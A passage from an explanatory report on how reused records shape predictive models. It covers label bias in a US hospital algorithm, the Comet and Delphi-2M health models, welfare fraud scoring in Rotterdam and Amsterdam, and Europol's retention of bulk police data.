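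| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict health conditions instead of costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those it selected. The new model was worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding ill ones. The hospital would therefore have had to decide whether it mainly wanted to save money or help the sickest patients. Using costs as the original label had favored saving money, without much discussion of that choice.

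Doctors who reviewed the scores corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. In a simulation that drew patients at random from those with similar scores, the share was 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

### What developers and regulators did next

When the researchers contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The new label cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions, with the same inputs and training method. They planned to develop it further for a future version of the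 product and hoped that other manufacturers would follow.

In October 2019, New York's insurance and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the algorithm, asking it to show that the product did not discriminate. In 2024, the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that support decisions about patients and use traits such as race, sex or age as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The algorithm in the study used age and sex, so the duty would probably cover it. But the algorithm's bias came from its label, while the duty to identify a tool depends on the tool's inputs.

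### Models trained on whole medical histories

Like Foresight, newer models learn to predict whatever event comes next in a patient's history, rather than a single chosen label. Researchers at Epic and Microsoft trained the Comet family of models this way on the histories of 118 million patients in Cosmos. These histories contained 115 billion events, including diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and the 1,500 most common billed procedures. The largest Comet model has one billion parameters.

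Comet estimates a patient's risk by simulating many possible futures from their medical history. If 20 out of 80 simulated futures include a stroke within three years, the estimated risk is 25%. Waxler and colleagues tested the models on 78 tasks and found that the largest generally matched or beat models trained for a single task. For example, Comet scored 0.77 at predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge, and the best specialised model scored 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect ranking. However, specialised models were better at predicting heart attacks and strokes in patients taking medication for high cholesterol.

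Delphi-2M is far smaller, with 2.2 million parameters. Its developers trained it on the diagnoses, sex, weight, smoking and drinking of 402,799 UK Biobank volunteers. It estimates the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and the time until a person's next disease. On the same scale, its average score was 0.76, falling to 0.70 for predictions ten years ahead. A single blood test predicted diabetes better than the model did. When Delphi-2M simulated people's lives from age 60, about 17% of the diseases it predicted for the first year were correct, compared with 12–13% for a prediction based on age and sex.

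Shmatko and colleagues also applied the unchanged model to 1.93 million people in Danish health registers. It scored 0.67, slightly below its 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank. The drop could have several causes, since Denmark's older diagnoses used a previous version of the ICD and its registers had no lifestyle data. A model that had mainly learned British record-keeping habits would probably have done much worse.

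### What the developers admit about the records

The Delphi-2M paper describes some of the associations the model learned as artefacts of incomplete data. One example is septicaemia, a dangerous reaction to infection. Hospitals diagnosed 93% of recorded cases, and the model predicted a rate eight times as high in people with any other hospital data as in people without it.

Another artefact came from how people joined UK Biobank. Volunteers had to be alive to enrol, mostly between 40 and 70, so the data contain no deaths before enrolment. Staff recorded everyone's weight, smoking and drinking when they joined, so a model could learn that having these details recorded increases the risk of death. To break this link, the developers randomly moved the dates of these records up to 20 years earlier or 40 years later. They accept that this probably also weakened what the model learned about the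 real effects of smoking and drinking.

UK Biobank's volunteers are also wealthier, better educated and more often white than the general population. Delphi-2M reproduces the differences in recorded illness between ethnic groups and between richer and poorer areas. Its developers caution against treating its associations as causes and suggest using such models alongside existing diagnostic methods rather than replacing them.

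Comet's developers acknowledge that documentation contains errors, that diagnosis codes do not always match what happened to the patient, and that records have gaps where patients received care outside Cosmos. They tried to reduce the gaps by including only adults with at least two face-to-face visits within two years. This makes histories more complete but leaves out people who rarely see a doctor, including some who need care and cannot get it. When Comet predicts a disease weeks before the diagnosis, the prediction may only reflect tests ordered by a doctor who already suspects the disease.

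Waxler and colleagues did not test how well Comet works for particular groups of patients, leaving that to future research. Unlike the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Comet includes race at the start of each history. This could help Comet correct for differences in care, or lead it to predict less care for Black patients because they received less in the past. The published averages don't show which of these happens.

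### Who agreed to the reuse of US records

Hospitals and clinics that use Epic's software choose whether to join Cosmos, and the law does not require them to ask their patients. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) restricts how US health providers and insurers use identifiable records, but not de-identified ones. An organisation can de-identify records by removing 18 listed types of identifier, or by having an expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small. HIPAA also allows organisations to share a "limited data set", which keeps details such as dates and postcodes, for research under a written agreement.

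Epic uses both a limited data set and expert determination. Health systems remove names and other direct identifiers before sending their records to Epic. Epic's software then shifts each patient's dates by a random amount, keeps only the state from their location and adds random noise to some values. An outside firm reassesses the risk that patients could be re-identified every quarter, according to Howat and colleagues.

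The process preserves the intervals between events because researchers need them. In medConfidential's example of a mother whose children's birthdays identify her, shifting the dates would hide the birthdays but keep the gaps between them. Someone who knew her state and those gaps could still search for a match. Epic's other safeguards make this harder, since users cannot export individual records or link them to outside data, and Epic can audit their searches. HIPAA does not limit the purposes for which anyone can reuse de-identified records, whereas European law would apply purpose limitation if the data remained personal.

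The limits on what the data can be used for come mainly from the "Rules of the Road", Epic's agreement with its customers, which Epic writes with a council elected by the participating organisations. *The Cosmos Collaborative* (Tarabichi, Frees and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2021 the rules were available to Epic's customers but not to the public. It describes a system for research and quality improvement that gave users only totals and averages, such as how many vaccinated children had a seizure. Tarabichi and colleagues thought users therefore needed no approval from a research ethics board. An institution had to contribute all the required data or none, and could not control which searches others ran on its data.

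Four years later, researchers trained Comet on individual histories from the same system. Epic and the council still do not require ethics approval, but their stated reason is now that the access arrangements prevent identification. Member organisations can set stricter rules. This shift resembles the gradual change that Koops describes, although Epic could fairly reply that it always intended Cosmos for research and better care. Epic provides Cosmos data and the resulting tools only to health systems that contribute, so some of the benefit may return to the patients, but those patients had no vote on the change. Other US software companies run similar databases, and *Opportunities and Challenges in Using National EHR Networks for AI* notes that the vendors control access to them.

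UK Biobank's volunteers, by contrast, agreed to the use of their health records in research, but they may not have expected everything a model makes possible. The Delphi-2M paper suggests that such models could inform insurers as well as health services and policymakers, and notes that uses which do not guide treatment need less regulation. The paper is referring to forecasts for whole populations, but the model makes predictions for individuals, much like the one in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's imagined hospital.

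### Whether more data or better labels remove the bias

A larger dataset reduces random errors, which tend to cancel out. But if one group consistently receives less care, additional records repeat the same shortfall. The manufacturer of the algorithm in Obermeyer's study had trained it on national data, and still found the bias when it checked 75 times as many patients as the researchers had.

Comet's results do not refute this, because its developers based their clinical tests on records from the same database. They found that larger models trained on more data predicted the records better, and that this improved results on nearly every test. But if doctors everywhere miss a disease in the same group of patients, a model that also misses it will score well. Howat and colleagues similarly warn researchers using Cosmos that, with so many patients, a change in billing can look like a statistically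 convincing rise in disease.

Adding a different kind of data can help more than adding more of the same kind. Cosmos joins records from more than 300 organisations, so it can include a diagnosis missing from the records of a patient's usual hospital. Sun and colleagues found that adding converted records from another country improved their model more than repeating records from one place. Laboratory results depend less on billing than diagnoses do, but they exist only for people whom a doctor has tested.

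The case for better labels is stronger, because changing the label removed 84% of the measured bias in Obermeyer's study. But the study measured bias by counting recorded conditions. If Carol misses so many appointments that nobody diagnoses one of her four conditions, her record will list only three, and she will rank below Anna even under the new label. The remaining bias could therefore be larger than the study's figure.

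Changing the label can also introduce a new distortion. Medicare Advantage already pays insurers according to recorded illness, which has encouraged them to record more of it. If hospitals allocated nurses by the number of diagnoses, a clinic could get its patients more nursing help by recording diagnoses more thoroughly. A clinician's assessment is a better label but is expensive to obtain. Normand and colleagues had records for 2.1 million adults, and their expert reviewed fewer than 300.

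Models such as Comet and Delphi-2M are trained before anyone chooses which outcome to predict. A hospital could ask Comet which patients will develop kidney failure, or which will make the most visits next year. If it gave extra help to the patients with the most predicted visits, it would repeat the mistake of using cost as a measure of need, because people who struggle to get appointments make fewer visits. To check whether the scores understated some patients' needs, the hospital would have to compare blood pressure and laboratory results between groups of patients with the same score, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. It could do this only for patients whose race and test results were on file.

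## Welfare files used to predict fraud in Rotterdam and Amsterdam

The Dutch city of Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and keeps files on them to pay the right amount and help them find work. From 2017 to 2021 it also used a model trained on those files to choose whom to investigate for fraud. Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model, tested it on real applicants and abandoned it. The hospital algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied went wrong because its label was cost. In both cities the labels came from earlier investigations, so they depended on whom officials had decided to investigate.

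The public knows how Rotterdam's model worked mainly because of Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and its partners. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes nearly two years of requests to governments across Europe. Only Rotterdam handed over a trained model and its code. It refused to release the training data, but it sent the reporters a web page of charts whose source code turned out to contain the underlying records. These records had no names or postcodes. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) reports that six years passed between the model's deployment and the first full public account of it.

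### Joining benefit records to job-coaching notes

Rotterdam began the project in August 2016 with the consultancy Accenture and a local university of applied sciences. *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2018), the city's own project report, describes how the team joined two systems. One recorded benefit payments and households. The other, used in the city's efforts to get people into work, held appointments, work experience, language skills and notes of conversations. Together they supplied 15 gigabytes of data on about 80,000 people.

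Some of the conversation notes were thousands of words long and included copied emails. In the first phase, the team counted how often about 1,400 common words appeared in each person's notes and gave the counts to the model. The counts did not improve its predictions.

In a privacy assessment from September 2016, the team said the project would not use existing data for a new purpose. It reasoned that the Participation Act, the Dutch welfare law, makes the city responsible both for paying benefits and for checking that people are entitled to them, and that the city had collected all the data under that act.

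That answer is defensible if the purpose is "carrying out the Participation Act". But someone who tells a job coach about debts or a lack of confidence is asking for help, and would hardly expect the coach's notes to count towards a fraud score. The team acknowledged that the conversation notes and emails were sensitive, but said that the project involved no vulnerable groups or specially protected data, such as health data, and would surprise nobody. Yet the model's inputs included a count of the impediments in each person's file, and the report mentions psychological, social and physical limitations. When asked whether people could withdraw their consent, the team replied that people could always give up the benefit.

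The assessment covered only the first phase, and the team promised a new one before each later phase. The assessment also stated that all data would stay on the city's own hardware. When city laptops proved too weak, the team consulted the privacy and security officers and then moved the work to a rented Amazon server in Frankfurt.

### How an investigation became a label

The files could not always show whether someone had cheated on purpose, so the team trained the model to predict "unlawfulness", meaning that a person received more than they were entitled to. A past case counted as unlawful if the investigation had led the city to reclaim money, end the benefit or adjust it, so deliberate deception and a mistake on a form received the same label. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a republished story by Lighthouse Reports and WIRED, the city says that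 many violations arise because recipients must immediately report small changes in their lives through a process many do not understand.

In the first data extract, the model linked home addresses in Suriname or the Dutch city of Breda to a much higher likelihood of receiving benefits unlawfully. Nobody living in either place could have been granted a Rotterdam benefit, so officials had most likely entered these addresses after investigations revealed them. To fix this problem, which is easy to miss when reusing old files, the team later wrote a script, nicknamed Tardis, that restored each file to its state just before the investigation began.

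### What raised a person's score

The version the reporters obtained was in use in 2020 and 2021. The city had trained it on data about 12,707 people it had previously investigated, using 315 variables. The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorted people using up to nine yes-or-no questions and gave each person a value, and each new tree was trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The model combined the values into a score between 0 and 1.

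The city ranked all recipients by score and investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. Some only had to supply documents such as bank statements, while others received home visits. One mother said investigators had searched her laundry, counted toothbrushes and asked intimate questions in front of her children. An official review later upheld her complaint.

Caseworkers' personal judgements supplied 54 of the fraud model's variables, including assessments of people's appearance and ability to persuade others. For general comments, the software recorded only whether the caseworker had filled in the field. A note that someone "shows no desire to achieve results" therefore had the same effect as one praising their ambition. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would be used in a fraud model.

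Braun and colleagues compared the model's scores for real people in the training data. They also changed one characteristic in everybody's record and ran the model again to isolate its effect.

Age had the largest effect, with younger people scoring higher. When the reporters marked everyone as speaking poor Dutch, the model flagged 2.2 times as many people as when they marked everyone as fluent. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. Parents were more than twice as likely to be flagged as people without children, and people with money problems were more than twice as likely as people without them, but part of this came from other differences between the groups. In a test that combined several traits, the model flagged a migrant mother more than five times as often as a single Dutch man.

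The model did not use ethnicity or place of birth, but about 20 of its variables concerned language. According to Braun and colleagues, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers selecting people as high risk because of their language to be indirect discrimination based on origin.

Different scores do not prove that the model was wrong about a group, because younger recipients, for example, might really receive incorrect payments more often. To check, the reporters needed the outcome of each investigation, which Rotterdam withheld on privacy grounds. Even those outcomes would have been hard to interpret, because the city had not chosen everyone it investigated in the same way.

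### Two neighbourhoods with the same error rate

Suppose two neighbourhoods, East and West, each have 1,000 welfare recipients, and the city overpays 200 of them (20%) in each. Officials check 400 people in East and 100 in West, picked at random within each neighbourhood. They find 80 overpayments in East and 20 in West. How the model rates the two neighbourhoods depends on how the developers turn these results into training data and how officials choose whom to check.

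| How the city makes its training data | Recorded error rate in East | Recorded error rate in West |
|---|---|---|
| Includes everyone and treats unchecked people as correct | 8% | 2% |
| Includes only checked people, picked at random | 20% | 20% |
| Includes only checked people, but follows tips in East | 40% | 20% |
| Includes only checked people, but checks those in East three times and counts any error | 49% | 20% |

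In the first row, East appears four times as risky only because officials checked there more often. The second row removes this distortion. The third row assumes that tips lead officials to 160 of East's 200 errors within their 400 checks, so the recorded rate reflects good tips rather than a higher underlying error rate in East. The fourth row assumes that each check has an independent 20% chance of finding an error. The chance that three checks all find nothing is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so about 49% of people have at least one recorded error.

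Rotterdam avoided the first mistake because it trained the model only on people it had investigated. But in the data used to develop the model, nearly all investigations followed a signal such as a tip or a report of income. The city also ran some random checks and some themed ones, such as checks of all men in one postcode. About half the people in the later training data had been receiving benefits unlawfully, compared with about 21% in a random sample. If tips were more common or more accurate for one group, the model would have learned to rate that group as riskier.

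The fourth problem also appeared during development. Where the city had investigated someone several times, the team used the first investigation that found something wrong, so people who had been checked more often had more chances to be recorded in the data as unlawful.

The number of earlier investigations was one of the model's most important inputs. Several others measured contact with the city, such as appointments in the past year. In a 2017 trial, everyone in the high-scoring group already appeared in the city's fraud records, compared with 41% of all recipients. Some were in the records only because of a tip. The project team asked whether people with frequent contact with officials were more likely to commit fraud or only more likely to be caught.

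The team warned that people who had once come under suspicion would find it hard to escape it, that the city would keep overlooking the same groups, and that the model could reinforce itself. In the example, if the model ranks East higher, investigators go there the next year, and their findings become new evidence for ranking it higher. The team proposed separate models for people with and without a record of unlawful benefits. Random checks also weaken the loop, and Rotterdam continued to add some to its training data.

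Some groups hardly appeared in the data. People under 27 made up about 7% of recipients, so a representative set would have included about 880 of them, but this one had 52. The model nevertheless relied on age more than on anything else.

### How well the model found errors

For the 2017 trial, the city investigated 151 people from the 1,000 with the highest scores and 101 people chosen at random from all recipients. The investigators did not know who was in which group. They ended a benefit or reclaimed money in 40.4% of the high-scoring cases and 30.7% of the random ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was clearer for ended benefits alone, at 22.5% against 8.9%.

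So the model's scores probably reflected a real pattern, though perhaps not only the intended one. High-scoring people were also more likely to leave welfare for a job or a course before anyone investigated them (8% compared with 3%), and the team suspected that the model was unintentionally predicting this too. Investigating someone who is about to start work saves little and may discourage them.

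The city of Rotterdam still called the trial a success and estimated that 3,000 investigations a year based on the highest scores would save about €2 million. In a later internal evaluation, the model performed 50% better than random selection. If 21 of every 100 random investigations find something, a model that is 50% better finds something in about 32, and the other 68 people are investigated needlessly. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who examined the city's performance chart for the reporters, called the result "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but the gain was small for a system that needed 315 facts about each person.

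### The city's auditor and the suspension

In April 2021, Rotterdam's independent court of audit, Rekenkamer Rotterdam, reported in *gekleurde technologie* that the city had no complete list of its algorithms, had put no one in overall charge of them and did not routinely evaluate whether they worked better than older methods. People called in for a re-examination could not find out what part the fraud model had played. The auditor also warned that the model could produce biased results, for example because it used low literacy, which can act as a proxy for another trait, and that the city had done too little to prevent this. The city's executive accepted all six recommendations.

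Within days, a trade union and a civil rights group, FNV and Platform Burgerrechten (2021), wrote to the city council asking it to stop profiling residents until somebody had established whether the practice was lawful, and to help recipients with their paperwork instead.

The city suspended the model later that year. The reporters attribute the suspension to criticism from outside auditors, while the city told them that its own tests had found bias it could not remove. The city had changed the selection of variables four times. The code also contained a script to check whether the model flagged some groups too often, but the city never ran it, relying on similar tests instead. That year, the city politician Richard Moti had maintained that there was "no bias in both the input and output".

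The audit came four years after deployment, when the model had already helped select thousands of people. It was still the first outside check to have an effect. The Lighthouse investigation appeared only in 2023, when the model was already out of use. The auditor could tell without the training data that nobody was properly in charge, but the reporters needed that data to show which groups scored higher and by how much.

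Annemarie de Rotte, Rotterdam's director of income, accepted the reporters' main findings and said the city wanted to learn from them. The city also defended its aim, arguing that if officials notice a change in someone's circumstances quickly, they can correct the benefit before the person owes a large debt. This is a good argument for frequent, friendly checks, but a weaker one for ranking people by suspicion.

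### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these problems when it developed its own model, Smart Check. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city released its code and documents as soon as reporters asked. The city then ran the reporters' tests on real applicants' records and gave the reporters the totals, so the records never left the city.

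Smart Check assessed new applications rather than people already on welfare. Caseworkers normally screened applications and passed doubtful ones to an investigator. The model was meant to take over this first screening. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias and outperform caseworkers.

The model used only 15 variables, none of which directly recorded gender, nationality or ethnic background. The city chose a type of model that shows how much each variable adds to a score. Any application scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, call the applicant in or visit their home. A high score did not lead to automatic rejection.

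Like Rotterdam, Amsterdam took its training labels from past investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", although caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city acknowledged that the label was open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been more suspicious of foreign applicants, the model would have learned to flag them more often, and a test against those labels would have counted some of its mistakes as correct.

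### Four ways to measure fairness

The city had to decide what a fair model would look like. For its first version, the results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality were:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
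| Wrongly flagged, among all those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the fourth, since flags against Dutch applicants were more often mistaken. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this dataset were labelled investigation-worthy. When two groups differ in this way, an imperfect model cannot treat them equally on every measure. Lighthouse Reports goes further and states that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. This happened in Amsterdam, but it is not mathematically necessary.

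Amsterdam chose the second measure, the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, and explained why. An unnecessary investigation can be distressing, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. This was a sensible choice, but the fourth measure would have been more useful to officials for judging how far they could trust a flag.

### Testing, reweighting and the live pilot

The city first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30% more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. On the whole, it was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

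The developers responded by reweighting the training data, making some examples count more than others. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants labelled investigation-worthy and more to non-Western applicants without that label. For Western applicants they did the reverse. This weakened the link between the label and anything associated with a migration background. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups.

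The city corrected the model only for nationality. The correction widened the gap on the fourth measure, the share of flags that were mistaken. The model had already been more likely to flag full-time parents wrongly, and the correction made this worse.

From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias had changed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also failed at its main task, because investigations increased while their chance of finding a problem barely changed. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would abandon the model.

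The model's scores were too high for ordinary applicants because more than half the cases in its training data were suspicious. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold would have cut the number of investigations. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The pilot's applicants may have differed from earlier ones, or the reversal may have been partly due to chance, since there were only three months of data, split into small groups. The city also could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran the analyses for the reporters.

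### The people whom the model would score

City officials believed they could prevent fraud while protecting people's rights, according to the account of Smart Check that the Pulitzer Center republished in 2025. In 2021 the city presented its plans to Amsterdam's Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on welfare, and dropped some variables in response to the council's criticism. The council still opposed the project, and in March 2022 it told the city to end the experiment, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was out of proportion to the small amount of fraud.

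The council could only advise, so the city was entitled to go ahead, and it did. Their disagreement went beyond bias, because the developers could reweight data to treat groups more equally without satisfying someone who objected to being scored for suspicion at all. The council had asked the city to end the project more than a year before the pilot, but the city stopped only when it found from its own figures that the model did not work.

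### Whether caseworkers do better

Amsterdam's attempt is stronger evidence than Rotterdam's because the city did most of what critics usually recommend. It used few variables, left out protected characteristics, chose a measure of fairness, tested the model before using it and published the results. The model was still neither fair nor useful, but these precautions allowed the city to discover this within months, whereas Rotterdam used its model for about four years.

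Defenders of such models reply that stopping them does not make the process fair. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased too: in the city's comparison, they were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and appeared less likely to wrongly investigate applicants with a foreign nationality than those with only a Dutch one. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) likewise trace Rotterdam's bias to ideas about the "ideal" welfare recipient that existed before the algorithm. A model's bias is also easier to measure, because anyone with access can change one detail in a file and see how the score changes, while a caseworker's decision can't be rerun in this way.

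This is a fair point, and Amsterdam would probably never have measured its caseworkers' bias without the project. It supports testing human decisions more often, but it doesn't justify using a model that performed no better than the caseworkers. The pilot also couldn't directly compare the model's biases with those of the caseworkers, because the model had replaced them.

Cities can also choose people at random. Random checks treat groups equally and show how common errors are, which neither tips nor scores can do. But they are less efficient. In Rotterdam's trial, 100 random investigations found about ten fewer cases than 100 based on high scores, and more of the people investigated had done nothing wrong. A city could reasonably accept these drawbacks, especially if it made the checks less intrusive.

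Algorithm Audit's *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* (2023) takes a position between the two sides. Its advisory committee reviewed the variables Rotterdam had used and concluded that a city may use algorithmic profiling to select people for re-examination, but only under strict conditions. The committee would allow more variables if the purpose were to offer help rather than to look for wrongdoing. The same information about someone's debts could then lead an adviser to call them. This is close to Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's proposal to apply purpose limitation to each use of a model.

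### The SyRI ruling and the Dutch position by 2026

A Dutch court had already ruled on System Risk Indication (SyRI), a national instrument that used linked files to detect benefit, allowance and tax fraud. In February 2020 it found that the law behind SyRI breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, according to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*. According to Liberties' *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, the intrusion was disproportionate because outsiders could neither see how the system worked nor check it. There was also a substantial risk of discrimination, since the government used SyRI in so-called problem neighbourhoods.

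A government that links files about people's income, homes and families therefore needs a law that both permits this and makes the system transparent enough for people to understand and challenge. The SyRI ruling did not directly cover a city's own model. Rotterdam continued to use its model for more than a year afterwards, although the city's auditor found a similar lack of transparency.

Elsewhere, the municipality of Nissewaard dropped its welfare fraud algorithm in 2021. The research institute TNO had found that the program gave different results for the same input and that it was hard to check whether the supplier had followed the rules, according to the government's written answer to parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2021).

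Dutch cities may still use algorithms in welfare. Rotterdam suspended its fraud model but worked on a replacement, and refused to give the reporters details of the new model. A second audit was considerably milder than the first, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*. In October 2025 the city revised its rules for AI and algorithms, citing the auditor's report, the advice of a new algorithm advisory board, its own experience and the EU's AI Act (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2025).

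Under the AI Act, systems that public authorities use to assess people's entitlement to essential benefits are high-risk. But in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for such systems until December 2027, the National Law Review reported. For now, a welfare recipient who suspects that a model selected them must first find out whether one was used, and then rely mainly on data protection and equal treatment law.

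## Police files used to build predictive models

The welfare models in Rotterdam and Amsterdam learned from data on people officials had already chosen to investigate. Police files have the same weakness, and they also cover victims, witnesses and people who merely exchanged messages with a suspect. Europol, the EU's police agency, collected huge quantities of such files and planned to train models on some of them. In Britain, the Ministry of Justice used police records to study who is likely to commit murder.

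### How Europol came to hold data on bystanders

National police forces send Europol data from their investigations, and its analysts look for links with cases in other countries. Under its 2016 regulation, Europol could analyse data only about suspects, people whom police had good reason to believe would commit crimes, their contacts and associates, victims, witnesses and informants. Someone therefore had to sort the people in each file into these categories and remove the data on anyone who did not fit.

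Sorting is manageable when a file concerns a few named suspects, but police increasingly collected data in bulk, from seized devices and intercepted communications, and sent it to Europol unsorted. A seized phone may contain messages from its owner's dentist as well as from an accomplice. Some datasets were too large for Europol's normal analysis network, so staff kept them in a separate forensic system. Often nobody knew whom a dataset concerned until an analyst began extracting names and other details.

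Europol said it deleted the leftover data once extraction was complete. But the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU bodies handle personal data, found that Europol had set no deadline for extraction, which could in principle last for years. Analysts could return to the raw data whenever an investigation produced a new lead. The store held at least four petabytes, or four million gigabytes, according to a Guardian report cited in BornCity's *Europol must delete data collected illegal from individuals*. By comparison, Rotterdam's files on 80,000 people came to 15 gigabytes.

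This is the gradual kind of function creep that Koops describes. Each dataset was sent to support police work on particular crimes. Together the datasets became a lasting archive that included people nobody had linked to a crime, although the regulation did not provide for such an archive.

### The supervisor's order

Europol asked the supervisor for advice about large datasets on 1 April 2019, according to an agency statement reproduced in *A data black hole*. The supervisor opened an inquiry that month and in September 2020 formally reprimanded Europol for breaking its own regulation. It did not yet order Europol to delete any data, because it thought the agency was better placed to find a solution that protected people without damaging its work.

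Europol then agreed to label the unsorted data, restrict access to it and review it every three months. But it refused to set a maximum storage period, saying it would keep data for "as long as is necessary and proportionate" to support an investigation. In October 2021, it asked the supervisor to postpone any deletion order until the EU had amended its regulation, which lawmakers were already negotiating. In the meantime, it offered a limit of twelve months with a possible extension of six, but no fixed limit for data from specific investigations it was supporting.

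The supervisor turned this down. On 3 January 2022 it notified Europol of a deletion order, which the EDPS (2022) announced a week later. Europol had six months to sort each new dataset and twelve months to sort those it already held. It had to delete whatever it had not sorted by these deadlines, and it could not use a dataset for anything else until it had finished sorting it.

The regulation set no time limit for holding unsorted data. The supervisor took the six-month limit from a rule on checking whether incoming data is relevant to Europol, and Europol could reasonably dispute that number. But the supervisor's main argument does not depend on it. If Europol may hold unsorted data only to sort it, the length of the criminal investigation cannot justify keeping it.

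### Why police want to keep the data

Detectives cannot know at the start which names will matter. Suppose an unidentified number appears in a phone that police seized in 2019, and in 2023 another country's police arrest the person who used that number. If Europol has deleted the 2019 data, it may miss the connection. Europol argued that new information often makes old data relevant, and that criminal networks commonly operate for more than ten years. It also wanted to keep some original datasets so that courts would accept the evidence taken from them.

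Europol responded by warning that the order would affect its ability to analyse large datasets for national police forces. Ylva Johansson, then the EU's home affairs commissioner, said the potential risk "is huge", according to IAPP's *Europol says EDPS order limiting data collection practices jeopardizes investigations* (2022).

These are serious arguments, and the supervisor accepted that Europol needed time to examine large datasets. The order did not require the national force that had seized a phone to delete its own copy of the data, so that force could still search it after a later arrest. But Europol would lose the chance to find links that no single country was looking for.

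This sharing across borders also creates the main risk for bystanders. Europol can compare a person's data with information from other countries and pass the results to other police forces. A misunderstanding that might have stayed in one local file can then affect that person in other countries.

### How the 2022 amendment overtook the order

The amended regulation took effect on 28 June 2022, before any deadline in the supervisor's order had passed. The order's six-month limit applied only to datasets that arrived on or after 4 January, so it could not have expired before July. The deadline for older data was January 2023. *General Court* (Wahl, 2023) explains that two transitional provisions let member states retroactively allow Europol to process large datasets they had sent before the regulation took effect.

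The amendment also created special rules for data that Europol had not finished sorting, and allowed the agency to use personal data in research and innovation projects. Data that police had gathered to solve crimes could now be used to develop new tools, which is a different purpose even if police later use those tools to solve crimes.

Lawmakers are entitled to change a purpose, and they did so publicly. The European Commission had proposed the amendment in 2020, more than a year before the deletion order, so it was not simply a reaction to the order. The amendment also does not fit Koops's account of function creep, because the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, debated it.

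The retroactive part is harder to defend. People whose data Europol had kept too long had no say, and the agency gained a way to keep data that its supervisor had told it to sort or delete. An agency that expects a more lenient law has less reason to comply promptly with the current one. Lawmakers could have given Europol more time for future datasets while leaving the order in force for the old ones.

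The supervisor went to court in September 2022 to have the two transitional provisions annulled, according to Agence Europe's *Retroactive data processing*. It argued that they undermined legal certainty and interfered with its independence. A year later, the EU's General Court dismissed the action without examining those arguments. It did so because the provisions did not directly affect the supervisor's legal situation, according to the CJEU's press release *The action brought by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS)* (2023).

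The supervisor appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. In May 2025 an Advocate General, whose opinion does not bind the judges, concluded that the supervisor had the right to sue (Riehle, in *AG*). The judges disagreed in a ruling that CDE Universitat de València (2026) dates to 17 November 2026.

EU institutions can challenge a law without showing that it affects them, but the supervisor, like a private person or company, has to show that it does. Baldari (2026), in *La Corte di giustizia contro il Garante europeo dei dati*, reports the judges' view that the supervisor is not a constitutional body and has a limited mandate. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU-dom gör EU:s dataskyddsmyndighet meningslös*, an article for a Swedish digital rights campaign, objects that this misses the point because the amendment had in practice cancelled the supervisor's decision, even though the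 supervisor had formally kept all its powers.

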